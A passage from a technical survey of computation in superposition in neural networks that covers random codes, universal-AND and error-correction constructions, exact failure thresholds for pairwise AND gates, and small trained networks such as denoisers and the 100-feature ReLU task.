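Any such bound applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If the twelve features in the cosine example became independent but kept the same variances, contributions from the other features would no longer add up to an accurate reconstruction of each one. With the same weights, the projector's total expected squared error would rise from 0 to 10v, out of a total variance of 12v.

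If P is a projector, there is also a bound on the effect of smaller changes. Let C′ be the covariance matrix of the new data, with deviations still measured from the old averages. The expected squared error on the new data is at most the sum of the eigenvalues of C beyond the largest d, plus the sum of the positive eigenvalues of C′ − C. In the example, the first sum is 0 and the second is 10v, so the bound is exact. The bound also holds for a ReLU readout with the same weights and bias if the features are never negative. A trained ReLU network is not exactly a projector, so its error would have to be calculated from its actual overlaps and biases.

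Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives "Christmas in July" as an example of an unusual combination that a network may need to read correctly. In the network of Prieto and colleagues, "July" would probably lower the readout of "Christmas", since the months' contributions nearly cancel and those on the December side are positive. A random code has no such preference for familiar combinations. Vompa proves that, without other noise, all readouts are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

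d ≥ 2k ln(2n/δ)/ε².

This holds for any fixed set of k active features with values between −1 and 1, provided the directions are random and independent of the values. With 16 of 10,000 features active, about 1,860 dimensions are enough to keep the error to at most 0.5 with 99% probability. The guarantee does not apply to the word autoencoder, because its directions depend on which words occur together.

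Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied linear readouts trained on only some combinations of yes-or-no concepts. They proved that the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular if the readouts are to classify every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set is used. The directions then cannot overlap, and the model needs at least as many dimensions as concepts. The requirement of identical probabilities is strict, and they found only approximately perpendicular directions in existing image models.

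Some evidence suggests that overlaps also make unfamiliar combinations harder for language models. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the angles between concept directions separately, then used those angles to predict errors on inputs that combine the concepts. Models made more errors when the directions were close, both when answering questions that require two steps of reasoning and when recalling facts in different languages. The measure ignores the sign of each overlap, so it cannot distinguish interference that raises the correct readout from interference that lowers it.

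## Boolean circuits built from random codes, with error correction between layers

The overlaps in the word autoencoder depend on its training data, so a calculation that treats its interference as noise can be badly wrong. The strongest argument for treating interference as noise comes from networks whose weights are drawn at random instead of trained. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such networks can compute with features in superposition over many layers without interference building up.

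The features are always 0 or 1, like the wires of a logic circuit, and at most k of the n features are 1 on any input. A feature counts as represented if a linear readout comes within ε of its correct value on every allowed input. The readout must be this accurate because if it were only higher whenever the feature is present, the gap could be too small for the next layer to use.

### All pairs in one layer

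An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The universal-AND task is to compute the AND of every pair of features in a single layer. One solution is to give each pair its own neuron, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), but 10,000 features would then need about 50 million neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with probability p. All connections have weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs 0 if at most one feature in its subset is active, and 1 if exactly two are. They read the AND of features i and j by averaging the outputs of all neurons whose subsets contain both.

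Errors occur when other active features are in the same subsets. If i and j are both active, the readout should be 1 but is too high by (k − 2)p on average. If only one of them is active, the readout should be 0 but averages (k − 1)p. If neither is active, a neuron gives a wrong output only if its subset contains at least two active features, so the average error is at most about k²p²/2. With three active features and p = 0.05, the average errors in these three cases are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.007.

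A smaller p reduces these errors, but it also leaves fewer neurons that contain both i and j, on average p²d in a layer of d neurons. If this number is small, one neuron with a large error can distort the average. Hänni and colleagues set p = log² n/√d, so that each pair shares about log⁴ n neurons. This is enough to make the averages reliable for all pairs at once, and p still shrinks as d grows. Three features share about log⁶ n/√d neurons, which falls below one in a very wide layer. For fixed k, a width of about log⁸ n/ε² keeps every error below ε.

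This width grows very slowly with n, but it is large even for 10,000 features, where log⁸ n is about 52 million and the guarantee offers no advantage over one neuron per pair. For a million features and ε = 1/4, the formula gives about 21 billion neurons, compared with 500 billion pairs. These figures omit the theorem's unspecified constant factor.

So far, each feature has had its own input line. If the features instead arrive in superposition in d dimensions, each neuron adds up noisy readouts of the features in its subset. Ignoring logarithms, a subset contains about n/√d features and each readout has an error of about 1/√d. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about √n/d^(3/4), which is small only if d is well above n^(2/3). The paper's abstract gives this width, although one of its theorems gives √n.

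### Layers with ordinary random weights

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer can represent all the ANDs without such design. Its weights can be drawn from a normal distribution, as they often are at the start of training, and its biases can be zero. The layer needs a width of about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

The readout for features i and j adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from i and j have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are active, weights with the same sign push a neuron's input further from zero than weights with opposite signs, which partly cancel. The ReLU keeps only positive inputs, so the same-sign neurons have the larger average output, and the readout can be scaled to make the difference 1. If j is inactive, the sign of its weight has no relation to the neuron's output, so the two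 groups have the same average and the readout is zero apart from noise of about 1/√d.

A random layer therefore contains many ANDs that nobody designed. Researchers often test for a concept in a trained network by fitting a linear probe, a readout learned from labeled examples. Hänni and colleagues warn that such a probe may find a combination of concepts that the network never uses. They suggest this could explain why probes have found arbitrary combinations in language models, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true.

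### Rounding between layers

A single layer can also compute ANDs of more than two features, and therefore any shallow circuit, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the circuit's depth. Using one network layer for each layer of gates works better for a deep circuit. However, each layer then receives the previous layer's errors, and each neuron adds up errors from many features. If each layer doubled the error, an initial error of 0.01 would exceed 0.5 after six layers.

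To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues follow each AND layer with an error-correction layer, which moves the features into a new random code. Each feature connects to each of the d neurons with probability 1/√(dk), so it connects to about √(d/k) neurons, and each connection has a random sign. Each neuron adds up the readouts of its features with these signs, and a staircase function made of ReLUs rounds the sum to a whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding is correct if the sum is within 1/3 of the right number.

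Rounding removes the old errors completely if they add up to less than 1/3 at every neuron. Each neuron connects to about n/√(dk) features. The designer draws the new signs independently of the old errors, so errors of size ε typically add up to about ε√(n/√(dk)), as in a random walk, even if the old errors are correlated. For fixed k and ε of about 1/√d, the sum is small if n is well below d^1.5.

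The new code also has interference, because two active features sometimes share a neuron. Any two features share only 1/k neurons on average, so about one of an active feature's √(d/k) neurons is also used by another active feature. If the rounding succeeded, the resulting error is about √(k/d) regardless of how large the old errors were, so errors do not accumulate from layer to layer.

A network of width d that alternates the two kinds of layer can emulate a circuit of width about d^1.5. The circuit can have any depth polynomial in n, and the network needs twice as many layers as the circuit. Each gate must have at most two inputs, and at most k features may be active at each layer of the circuit, not just in the input. The network's width must be about n^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors.

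Those factors matter at realistic sizes. Even when a previous correction layer has left only small errors, the old errors at a neuron have a standard deviation of about √(n√k/d^1.5). This should be at most about 1/15 to keep every neuron in a wide layer within 1/3 of the right number. With four active features, a layer within this limit can hold more features than it has neurons only if it has more than about 200,000 neurons. A real network could tolerate a few wrongly rounded neurons, so a narrower layer might be enough.

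### Resetting values to exactly 0 and 1

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reduced the width by tailoring the network to the ANDs that must be computed. Suppose there are m of them. If a feature takes part in only a few, connecting it to a large random subset of neurons causes needless interference. They instead give each AND its own small random set of neurons and connect both of its inputs to that set. For features that take part in more than m^(1/4) of the ANDs, they keep the earlier approach of giving each input its own random set. When at most two inputs are active, about √m log m neurons are enough.

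Their error correction works on each value x separately, in two steps:

y = ReLU(x − 1/4), then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y).

Any value of at most 1/4 becomes exactly 0, and any value of at least 3/4 becomes exactly 1. Values in between can stay in between, so Adler and Shavit had to prove that the interference never produces such values. The outputs are then exact, so one can chain any number of these layers without accumulating errors.

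After building the network, the designer runs it on every input with one or two active features and draws new weights if any output is wrong, so correctness does not depend on a lucky draw. The method extends to k active features, but the width then grows by a factor of about k2^k log n. For k = 16, k2^k alone is about a million.

Adler and Shavit proved that no other design can have a width much smaller than √m log m for two active inputs. There are m! ways to assign the m ANDs to the outputs, and an architecture that can implement all of them needs different parameters for each, so its parameters must contain at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log m. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, a d-by-d matrix holds on the order of d² bits, so a network with a fixed number of layers needs a width of at least about √(m log m). For example, a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with 8-bit weights has enough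 bits for at most about 480,000 ANDs.

A similar bound holds even if the network errs on a fixed fraction, below one half, of a suitable set of test inputs. The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter. No such limit applies to features that a layer only stores, whose number can grow exponentially with d.

The universal-AND layer is consistent with the bound, even though it represents about n²/2 ANDs with a width that grows only like a power of log n, because the neuron count excludes the readouts that select individual pairs. When a later layer has to use particular ANDs, its weights must contain the corresponding readouts, and the bound applies.

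### Small networks inside a large one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, Apollo Research, 2024) replaces the logic gates with whole networks. It combines many small networks, each with its own task, into one large network that works as long as only a few of the small ones are active at a time. Each small network's activations occupy a random subspace of the large network's activations. Many neurons in the large network implement each neuron of a small network, and averaging over them recovers that neuron's value.

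This creates two kinds of interference. Because the subspaces overlap, each small network receives a little of the others' activations. Neurons can also misfire when two active small networks share them, but averaging makes this effect negligible in a wide network. The overlap between subspaces therefore limits how many small networks fit. That number grows roughly in proportion to the large network's parameter count rather than its neuron count, consistent with Adler and Shavit's argument that every operation takes some bits to specify.

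The construction has no rounding step, so the small networks must tolerate some noise. A commenter obtained the same noise as Apollo Research for one layer but calculated that it would grow too much from layer to layer. The commenter also reported that a different embedding seemed to work. A sequel with corrected mathematics appeared in June 2025. Apollo Research added a note to the original that August, acknowledging that some of the mathematics was wrong but saying that the main conclusions had changed little. Treating interference as noise had given a reasonable estimate for one layer but did not guarantee that the errors would stay small over many layers.

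### How much the readout matters

All these constructions use linear readouts to get the features out of superposition before applying a nonlinearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for one fixed set of linear readouts to work on every input with at most k active features. A random code works if every overlap is below ε/k, which takes a width of about k² log n for a fixed ε. They proved that any code needs at least on the order of

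(k²/log k) log(n/k)

dimensions, even with untied readouts.

Their proof starts from the n-by-n matrix of inner products vᵢ · wⱼ between readouts and feature directions. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, such a matrix cannot have low rank if all its off-diagonal entries are tiny. Garg and colleagues apply this theorem to every group of n/(4k + 1) features. If d is too small, every such group contains a pair whose inner product exceeds ε/k in absolute value. A result from graph theory then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some readout to have at least 2k large inner products. At least k of them have the same sign, and when k of the corresponding features are active together, the interference exceeds ε.

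Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid this limit for binary features if k is below √n, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two values. If the ReLU's output separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it, the linear readout with a suitable threshold does too.

The proof concerns inner products between readouts and directions, not between pairs of directions. Garg and colleagues constructed a code in which all the feature directions nearly coincide but every readout is still accurate. They added one large vector to every direction and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every readout. Large overlaps between a trained network's feature directions therefore do not prove that its features interfere strongly.

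Sparse optimization needs a much smaller width. Among all lists of feature values that could have produced the activations, it finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable code of width on the order of k log(n/k), this exactly recovers every list with at most k nonzero values. Because sparse optimization solves for all the features together, rather than separately as a linear readout does, it can account for the interference that each active feature causes.

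Linear readouts need a width proportional to k² partly because they must work on every input. Vompa's guarantee for a random code covers one fixed set of active features at a time, so it requires a width proportional only to k. The table compares the widths for 10,000 features with 16 active, allowing errors of up to 0.5 for the linear readouts. The last row uses the Lasso, a standard form of sparse optimization. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the Lasso finds the active features from about 2k log(n − k) dimensions.

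| Readout of a random code | Guarantee | Growth of width | Width in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | every input | k² log n | 37,700 |
| Linear | a given input, with 99% probability | k log n | 1,860 |
| Sparse optimization (Lasso) | a given input, with high probability | k log n | 295 |

The first width is more than 10,000 dimensions, which would be enough to give every feature its own dimension, so superposition has no benefit there. The ten sets of perpendicular directions from the first section give the same guarantee in only 1,024 dimensions.

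The gap between readouts also affects sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features, and its usual one-step encoder has nearly the same limits as a linear readout. Vompa points out that a transformer can do several rounds of sparse decoding across its layers. A language model could therefore store features more densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can read them.

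### From most random draws to one given network

In their proof, Hänni and colleagues fix the input before drawing the weights at random. For any fixed input, the probability of a wrong output falls faster than any power of 1/n, so it stays negligible when added up over many layers. This holds even if an adversary chooses the input, as long as the adversary hasn't seen the weights. If k is fixed, there are at most about n^k possible inputs, so most draws give a network that is right on all of them once n is large enough.

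None of this certifies a particular network. The check that Adler and Shavit use for two active features takes about 50 million runs when n is 10,000. With three active features it would take about 170 billion, and with 16 about 5 × 10⁵⁰. Sorting the overlaps, as in the test of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, is much faster, but it certifies only a single readout step, and only when k is small enough that even the worst case is safe.

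The proofs also do not cover trained networks, whose weights depend on the data. Even if training can find similar constructions, their weights may not be random enough for the proofs to apply. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares 40 matrices from released models with random codes of the same shape. Of these, 24 contain feature directions learned by sparse autoencoders, and 16 are weight matrices from a language model's layers.

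For each matrix, Borobia and colleagues calculated the smallest total squared interference that any linear readout could achieve at full signal strength. The random codes came within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum, n(n − d)/d. All 40 trained matrices had more interference, between 0.55% and 20% above the minimum, because some features overlapped with the rest much more than others did. The researchers also calculated how many features can be active before there is at least one feature that no linear readout can recover. The trained matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the random codes. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders in the same way on a model with random weights, total interference was at most 0.65% above the minimum. Most of the excess therefore came from what the language models had learned rather than from the method of finding features.

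## How often a random code fails: exact thresholds for pairwise AND

The proofs of Hänni and colleagues omit constant factors, so we can't use them to calculate how wide a particular layer must be. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (also titled *The Ball and the Box*), worked out the constants for a simpler layer. They found that its errors are strongly correlated even though its directions are fully random. The width it needs therefore depends on how we define reliability.

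The layer reads a random code whose n directions are drawn from a normal distribution and have length about 1. Each input activates k random features, all with value 1. Every pair of features has its own threshold unit, or gate, which adds the tied readouts of the two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a bias θ. Without interference, the sum would be 2 if both features are active, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is, so any θ with 1 ≤ θ < 2 would give the right answer. The midpoint of this range is 3/2. The width d counts only activation dimensions, whereas the universal-AND construction also limits the number of neurons that compute the ANDs.

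With 10,000 features and 16 active, there are about 50 million gates. Both features are active for 120 of them, and exactly one is active for 159,744.

### Why gates fail together

Interference gives each feature's readout an error with a standard deviation of about √(k/d). All 50 million gates use the same 10,000 readouts. If an active feature reads 1.3 instead of 1, then with the midpoint bias, each of its 9,984 gates with inactive features fails whenever the inactive feature reads above 0.2. An inactive feature that reads 0.5 causes an error in its gate with every active feature that reads above 1, typically about half of them.

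A few extreme readouts therefore determine whether the whole layer is correct. The two smallest active readouts must add up to more than θ. The largest active readout plus the largest inactive one must be at most θ, as must the sum of the two largest inactive readouts. Li and colleagues point out that this check is exact for any directions, including trained ones, if every gate adds two feature readouts and all gates have the same bias. Each check covers only one input.

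Because errors come in groups, two natural criteria for reliability differ. The first requires the expected number of wrong outputs to tend to zero, and the second requires the probability that every output is correct to tend to one. The first implies the second, since the probability of at least one error cannot exceed the expected number of errors. But the second can hold without the first. If one draw of a random code and input in a million had a billion wrong outputs and the others had none, the layer would almost always be right, but the expected number of errors would be 1,000.

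### The ball and the box

Most failures come from gates with exactly one active feature. We can plot each of these gates as a point, with the error in the active feature's readout on the horizontal axis and the error in the inactive feature's readout on the vertical axis, both in standard deviations. A gate fails if its two errors add up to more than the margin θ − 1, so the failing gates lie beyond a diagonal line.

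The largest of N independent standard normal values is close to √(2 log N) when N is large, where log is the natural logarithm. The horizontal coordinates therefore reach about λ₁ = √(2 log k), and the vertical coordinates reach about λ₀ = √(2 log(n − k)). Every active feature has a gate with every inactive one, so the points form a grid that fills a rectangle, the box. The layer is correct if the diagonal line passes outside the box's upper right corner, where the errors sum to λ₁ + λ₀.

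The expected number of errors depends only on each gate's own probability of failing, so it would be the same if each of the k(n − k) gates had independent interference. The points would then form a disc (the ball) with radius √(2 log(k(n − k))) = √(λ₁² + λ₀²). The expected number of errors is small only if the diagonal line passes outside this disc. The largest sum of errors in the disc is √2 × √(λ₁² + λ₀²).

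The corners of the rectangle lie on the edge of the disc, but unless the rectangle is a square, the disc extends further in the direction where the two errors are equal. In the example, λ₁ is 2.35 and λ₀ is 4.29, so the largest sum is 6.65 in the rectangle and 6.92 in the disc. The disc's largest sum occurs where both readouts are 3.46 standard deviations too high. With 16 active features, one reads that high on only about one draw in 230. When this happens, two or three of the 9,984 inactive features typically do too, so several gates fail together. Such draws raise the expected number of errors but have little effect on how often the layer is entirely right.

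### Four thresholds

With the midpoint bias, the margin is 1/2. For every output to be correct, λ₁ + λ₀ standard deviations, each equal to √(k/d), must fit within this margin, so d must be at least 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)². For the expected number of errors, replacing the box with the ball gives a threshold on d of 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²).

A higher bias works better because the gates with two active features need a smaller margin. There are far fewer of them, and their sums fall at most about 2λ₁ standard deviations below 2. The two margins, θ − 1 and 2 − θ, add up to 1, so in the best case 3λ₁ + λ₀ standard deviations have to fit within 1. For joint correctness in the example, the best θ is about 1.59. The remaining 49.8 million gates have no active feature and almost never fail, because their sums would have to rise from 0 to θ.

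| Criterion | Bias | Required width d | Limit if log k is much smaller than log n | k = 16, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero (ball) | Midpoint | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16k log n | 3,070 |
| Every output correct (box) | Midpoint | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8k log n | 2,830 |
| Expected number of errors near zero (ball) | Optimized | 2k(√2 λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4k log n | 2,170 |
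| Every output correct (box) | Optimized | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2k log n | 2,060 |

Li and colleagues proved that these thresholds are sharp as k and n/k grow. If the width exceeds a threshold by any fixed percentage, the layer meets the criterion in the limit. If it falls short by a fixed percentage, the expected number of errors tends to infinity, or the probability that every output is correct tends to zero.

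In the limit of large n, the midpoint bias requires four times the width that the optimized bias does. At a fixed width, this reduces the number of features a layer can handle to its fourth root, so a layer that could handle a trillion features with the optimized bias could handle only about a thousand with the midpoint bias.

The simple limits are inaccurate at the size of the example. The last one would give 295 dimensions instead of 2,060, because log 16 (2.8) is not much smaller than log 10,000 (9.2). The full formulas are also asymptotic, and they overestimate the extremes here. For example, λ₁ is 2.35, but the largest of 16 normal values averages only about 1.77.

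For the box, Li and colleagues also use exact normal quantiles to calculate more accurate centers for the transition between failure and success. In the example, these are about 1,770 dimensions with the midpoint bias and 1,110 with the optimized one. The layer is still unreliable at these widths, since their limiting formulas put the probability that every output is correct at about 30% with the midpoint bias and 15% with the optimized one.

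Their exact formula for one gate's error probability shows that the transition is gradual. With the midpoint bias, the expected number of wrong outputs is about 25 at 1,770 dimensions, 0.4 at 2,830 and 0.2 at 3,070. At 1,770 dimensions, the chance of no wrong outputs is about 30%, whereas it would be about one in 70 billion if gates failed independently.

The readout needs less width if it first rounds each feature to 0 or 1 and then computes exact ANDs. The threshold is then k(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 710 dimensions in the example. Adding two noisy readouts before rounding also adds their errors, whereas rounding first removes each error separately, as in the error-correction layers of the previous section.

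A real layer may also carry features that these gates do not read. If those features have independent random directions, they add interference but no new gates. The k in front of each formula then becomes the total number of active features, while λ₁ and λ₀ stay the same. If the gates read only a quarter of the active features, all four thresholds are four times as high.

### Simulations with a trillion features

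Li and colleagues derived the exact joint distribution of the readouts, so they could simulate a layer without building its code. They needed only the active readouts and a few extreme inactive ones, which let them test codes far too large to store. They used 4,096 draws at each setting.

One test had 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about 1.1 trillion. At about 369,000 dimensions, which is 35% above the center for the optimized bias, every output was correct on 3,984 draws with the bias designed for joint correctness, 3,912 with the bias designed for the expected number of errors, and only 2 with the midpoint bias.

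To separate the two criteria further, the researchers increased the number of features to 1,024⁶⁴, which no real network could have. With the midpoint bias and 1.5 times the width at its center, every output was correct on all 4,096 draws, but the expected number of wrong outputs was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. They calculated this expected number by numerical integration because the draws responsible for it are so rare that sampling would almost never find one.

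Sample averages can also be inaccurate at less extreme sizes. In the trillion-feature test at 369,000 dimensions, the sample average was 0.063 errors per draw, with a standard error of 0.011, but the exact value was 0.327. A small standard error is therefore weak evidence that the average is accurate when rare draws contribute much of it. The fraction of draws with every output correct does not have this problem.

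### A tiny error rate on a layer that usually fails

A third criterion, the average fraction of wrong outputs, is much easier to satisfy. Li and colleagues proved that this fraction tends to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, however many features there are. Nearly all pairs contain no active feature, and the gates for those pairs almost never fail.

In the trillion-feature test, the center for the optimized bias is about 273,000 dimensions. At that width, at least one output was wrong on 85% of draws, and the expected number of wrong outputs was 427. Because there are about 6 × 10²³ gates, the average error rate was 7.1 × 10⁻²². At 60% of that width, no draw was entirely correct, but the error rate was 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁸. A layer that output 0 for every pair would have a lower error rate than this, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁹, because so few pairs are active together.

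### Two adversaries

All these thresholds are for randomly chosen active features. An adversary who knows the directions can pick one gate and activate one of its two features, along with the k − 1 other features that interfere most with the gate. In the example with 2,830 dimensions, this raises a typical gate's sum from 1 to about 2.3, far above the midpoint bias. Protecting even one typical gate from this attack would take about 18,000 dimensions, more than the number of features.

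Li and colleagues proved that the width must grow like k² log n for the layer to be right on every input, if it uses the midpoint bias and log k is much smaller than log n. Garg and colleagues' lower bound for recovering single features from any linear code grows almost as fast.

Another adversary changes the activations instead of the input. The most efficient change is along the sum of a gate's two feature directions, which has length about √2. With the midpoint bias, some gate is always within about 1/2 of its threshold, so a change of length 0.35 can make it fail. With k = 16 active features, the activations have length about 4. This length grows like √k but the required change does not, so the required change becomes smaller relative to the activations as more features are active.

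Extra width defends against the adversary who chooses features, but it gives little protection against changes to the activations. Even with no interference, the margin is only 1/2. In a sufficiently wide layer, Li and colleagues' bound guarantees that every output stays correct for changes shorter than about 0.25. The bound applies whether or not any input could produce the change, but attacks on trained classifiers depend on which changes inputs can produce.

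### Independent weights and dependent errors

A proof can add up the error probabilities of all the gates to get an upper bound on the probability of at least one error, however the errors are related. But this method requires the width given by the ball, which for pairwise AND can be up to twice the width needed for joint correctness. An estimate that treats the gates as independent requires about the same width, but it can be badly wrong about how often the layer fails at smaller widths, as in the case with 25 expected errors.

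The effect depends on how much the gates share features. If no two gates share a feature, the box gives no advantage over the ball. Li and colleagues also studied a case in which each active feature has gates with its own separate group of inactive partners. In that case, sharing reduces the required width only when each group contains more than k features. Treating the gates as independent can therefore be reasonable for a sparse circuit but wrong for one that computes the AND of every pair.

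The thresholds also describe an average over random codes, but they still limit how often most individual codes fail. If 1% of all draws fail, at least 90% of codes must fail on no more than 10% of inputs, since otherwise the total would exceed 1%. Finding out whether a particular code is among them requires testing it on random inputs.

Some guarantees require random inputs but not a random code, like the one in the first section for values with random signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved another for recovering single features. It applies to any code, including a trained one, that covers the space evenly and has small enough overlaps. If features are active independently, the theorem allows the average number active to be on the order of d/log n, but its constants make it weak at moderate sizes. For ten sets of perpendicular directions in 1,024 dimensions, it guarantees 99% reliability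 only with an average of about three active features, while the worst-case argument in the first section already covers 16.

The box result for pairwise AND relies on the exact joint distribution of readouts from normally distributed directions. Li and colleagues showed that other random distributions give nearly the same error probability for a single gate, at least with the midpoint bias. They list two open problems: whether the threshold for joint correctness also carries over to those distributions, and what it would be for learned directions.

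## Networks trained to clean up or compute in superposition

Several researchers have trained small networks on tasks in which interference is the main difficulty, rather than using random directions or hand-designed weights as in the last two sections. One task is to remove noise from sparse features, and another is to compute more functions than the network has neurons. The trained weights often look random, but a calculation that treats them as random may still be wrong.

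### A network that removes noise

In January 2026, Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of the error-correction construction by Hänni and colleagues, described a trained denoising network in an informal, preliminary write-up of joint work. The input is a list of 3,072 feature values, of which two or three are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little Gaussian noise added to each. The network must output the list without the noise, but all the information has to pass through 1,024 hidden units, so the features are in superposition there.

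Each hidden unit applies the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, which almost erases small inputs and limits large ones. An input of 0.1 becomes 0.001, and 1.5 becomes 0.74. Nearly all the correct values are zero, so a network trained with plain squared error could get a low loss by outputting zero everywhere. Vaintrob rebalanced the loss to discourage this.

For comparison, Vaintrob trained a second network with the same number of weights but more hidden units than features. This network had no superposition, and its weights settled on a few exact values. In the network with superposition, the weights from features to hidden units clustered near 0 and ±1.5, with no obvious pattern to the scatter within each cluster.

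Vaintrob attributes the scatter to frustration, a concept from the physics of magnets. For example, three atoms might sit at the corners of a triangle, each with a spin that points up or down, where any two atoms have less energy if their spins are opposite. Because three spins have only two directions to point in, at least one pair must match. Six of the eight possible arrangements have exactly one matching pair, and these six share the lowest energy. In a large triangular lattice, the number of lowest-energy arrangements grows exponentially with the number of spins, and most of them look disordered.

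Feature directions conflict in a similar way. Overlaps raise the loss, but 3,072 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 1,024 dimensions, and moving two of them apart may push others together. Using a simplified theoretical model, Vaintrob argues that almost any random pattern of zero, positive and negative weights is close to optimal if the proportion of nonzero weights is right. All the nonzero weights into a hidden unit must have the same sign. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit does not change the network's output, because the activation function is odd. The random pattern therefore amounts to connecting each hidden unit to a random subset of the features, as in Hänni and colleagues' universal-AND layer.

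Given a pattern, each weight moves to the value that minimizes the loss. Some features share more hidden units than others, so the adjustments differ from weight to weight. Someone who knew the whole pattern could in principle calculate these adjustments, even though they look random, because Vaintrob finds that there is usually only one local minimum near each pattern.

The evidence for the random model is mixed. Vaintrob reports that random patterns explain the trained weights well but gives no figures. The theory predicts that the scatter approaches a normal distribution in large networks. The central cluster looked roughly normal, but the outer clusters seemed to contain two kinds of weights. With a GELU activation and a softmax loss, which are more typical of language models, weights in different clusters were correlated, so a model that draws each weight independently would be wrong.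 With 768 features and 512 hidden units, close to the point where superposition becomes unnecessary, the weights had a regular structure that Vaintrob could not model.

### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

The denoising network only has to return its input. Researchers have disagreed about whether networks also learn to compute in superposition, focusing on a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It takes 100 features, each usually zero and otherwise uniform between −1 and 1, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each feature x. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplies the x, so the 50 neurons only have to supply ReLU(x).

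An obvious solution for a network with 50 neurons and 100 features is to compute the ReLU of 50 features exactly and ignore the other 50. Each ignored feature has an expected squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all the features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss than this and treated all the features alike, so it seemed to compute all 100 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The features enter a 1,000-dimensional space along fixed random directions, and the network reads its output along the same directions. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the residual connection returns each feature plus a little of the others, and the neurons have to correct for this. Their real target is

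y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M contains the overlaps between different features with their signs reversed. The overlaps are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Interference had become part of the task.

To test the effect of M, Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on these labels. When M was zero, the network's loss on sparse inputs did not fall below 0.0833. They then filled M with random numbers and varied the standard deviation of these numbers from 0 to 0.08. According to the earlier forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the loss fell almost linearly at first, reached its minimum at a standard deviation of about 0.03, and then rose again.

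When Bhagat and colleagues continued training a network without the mixing it had been trained with, its loss immediately rose to at least the level of the obvious solution. This is evidence against Braun and colleagues' suggestion that the mixing only helped training find a good solution, because in that case the advantage should remain after the mixing stops. Shi and colleagues point out that the loss curves come from single training runs without error bars.

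### Why squared error gives no advantage to superposition

One can confirm the main result without training a network. The outputs are linear combinations of 50 neuron values, so they lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 100-dimensional output space, whatever the neurons compute. As in PCA, the squared error is lowest when this subspace contains as much of the target's mean square as possible. When M is zero and the features are independent and rare, the target's mean square is almost equal in every direction, so any network misses about half of it. If each feature is active with probability p, the loss cannot fall below 1/12 − p/32, which is 0.0830 for p = 0.01, so a network that computed in superposition could do almost no better than one that ignored half the features.

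Mixing makes the target smaller in some directions than in others. If M is symmetric, the target's mean square along an eigenvector with eigenvalue m is proportional to

1/6 + m/3 + m²/3

when features are rare. For m = −0.3, this is 0.097 instead of 0.167, because the mixing partly cancels the ReLU term. Ignoring such a direction therefore costs less. The linear term fits the nearly linear fall in loss, and the squared term fits the later rise. Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons indeed read and wrote mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace where M has positive eigenvalues. The formula only limits how low the loss can go, however, and they could not fully explain the trained weights. Weights that they constructed from M alone beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network.

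The entries of M were random but stayed fixed throughout training, so the network could adapt to them. If M had been redrawn for every input, it would have been noise and could only have raised the loss.

In a July 2026 post, Linda and Phil studied the same problem for features that are always 0 or 1. When exactly one of n features is active, a code that stores d features exactly and drops the rest has an expected squared error of (n − d)/n. They found the same error for the triangle and the tetrahedron with linear readouts, and for codes in which groups of features share a single neuron. They suspected that every code that uses all d dimensions has this error with its best linear readout. This follows from the same subspace argument.

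This limit does not apply to the autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues because they apply a ReLU after the readout. Their outputs do not have to lie in a d-dimensional subspace, so squared error can favor superposition.

### A loss that punishes large errors

Lucius Bushnaq, a co-author of the original network, suggested a different loss in a comment on the forum version of Bhagat and colleagues' work. Computation in superposition does many things at low precision, so the loss should penalize large errors more heavily. For example, one error of 1 has the same sum of squares as four errors of 1/2, but four times the sum of fourth powers.

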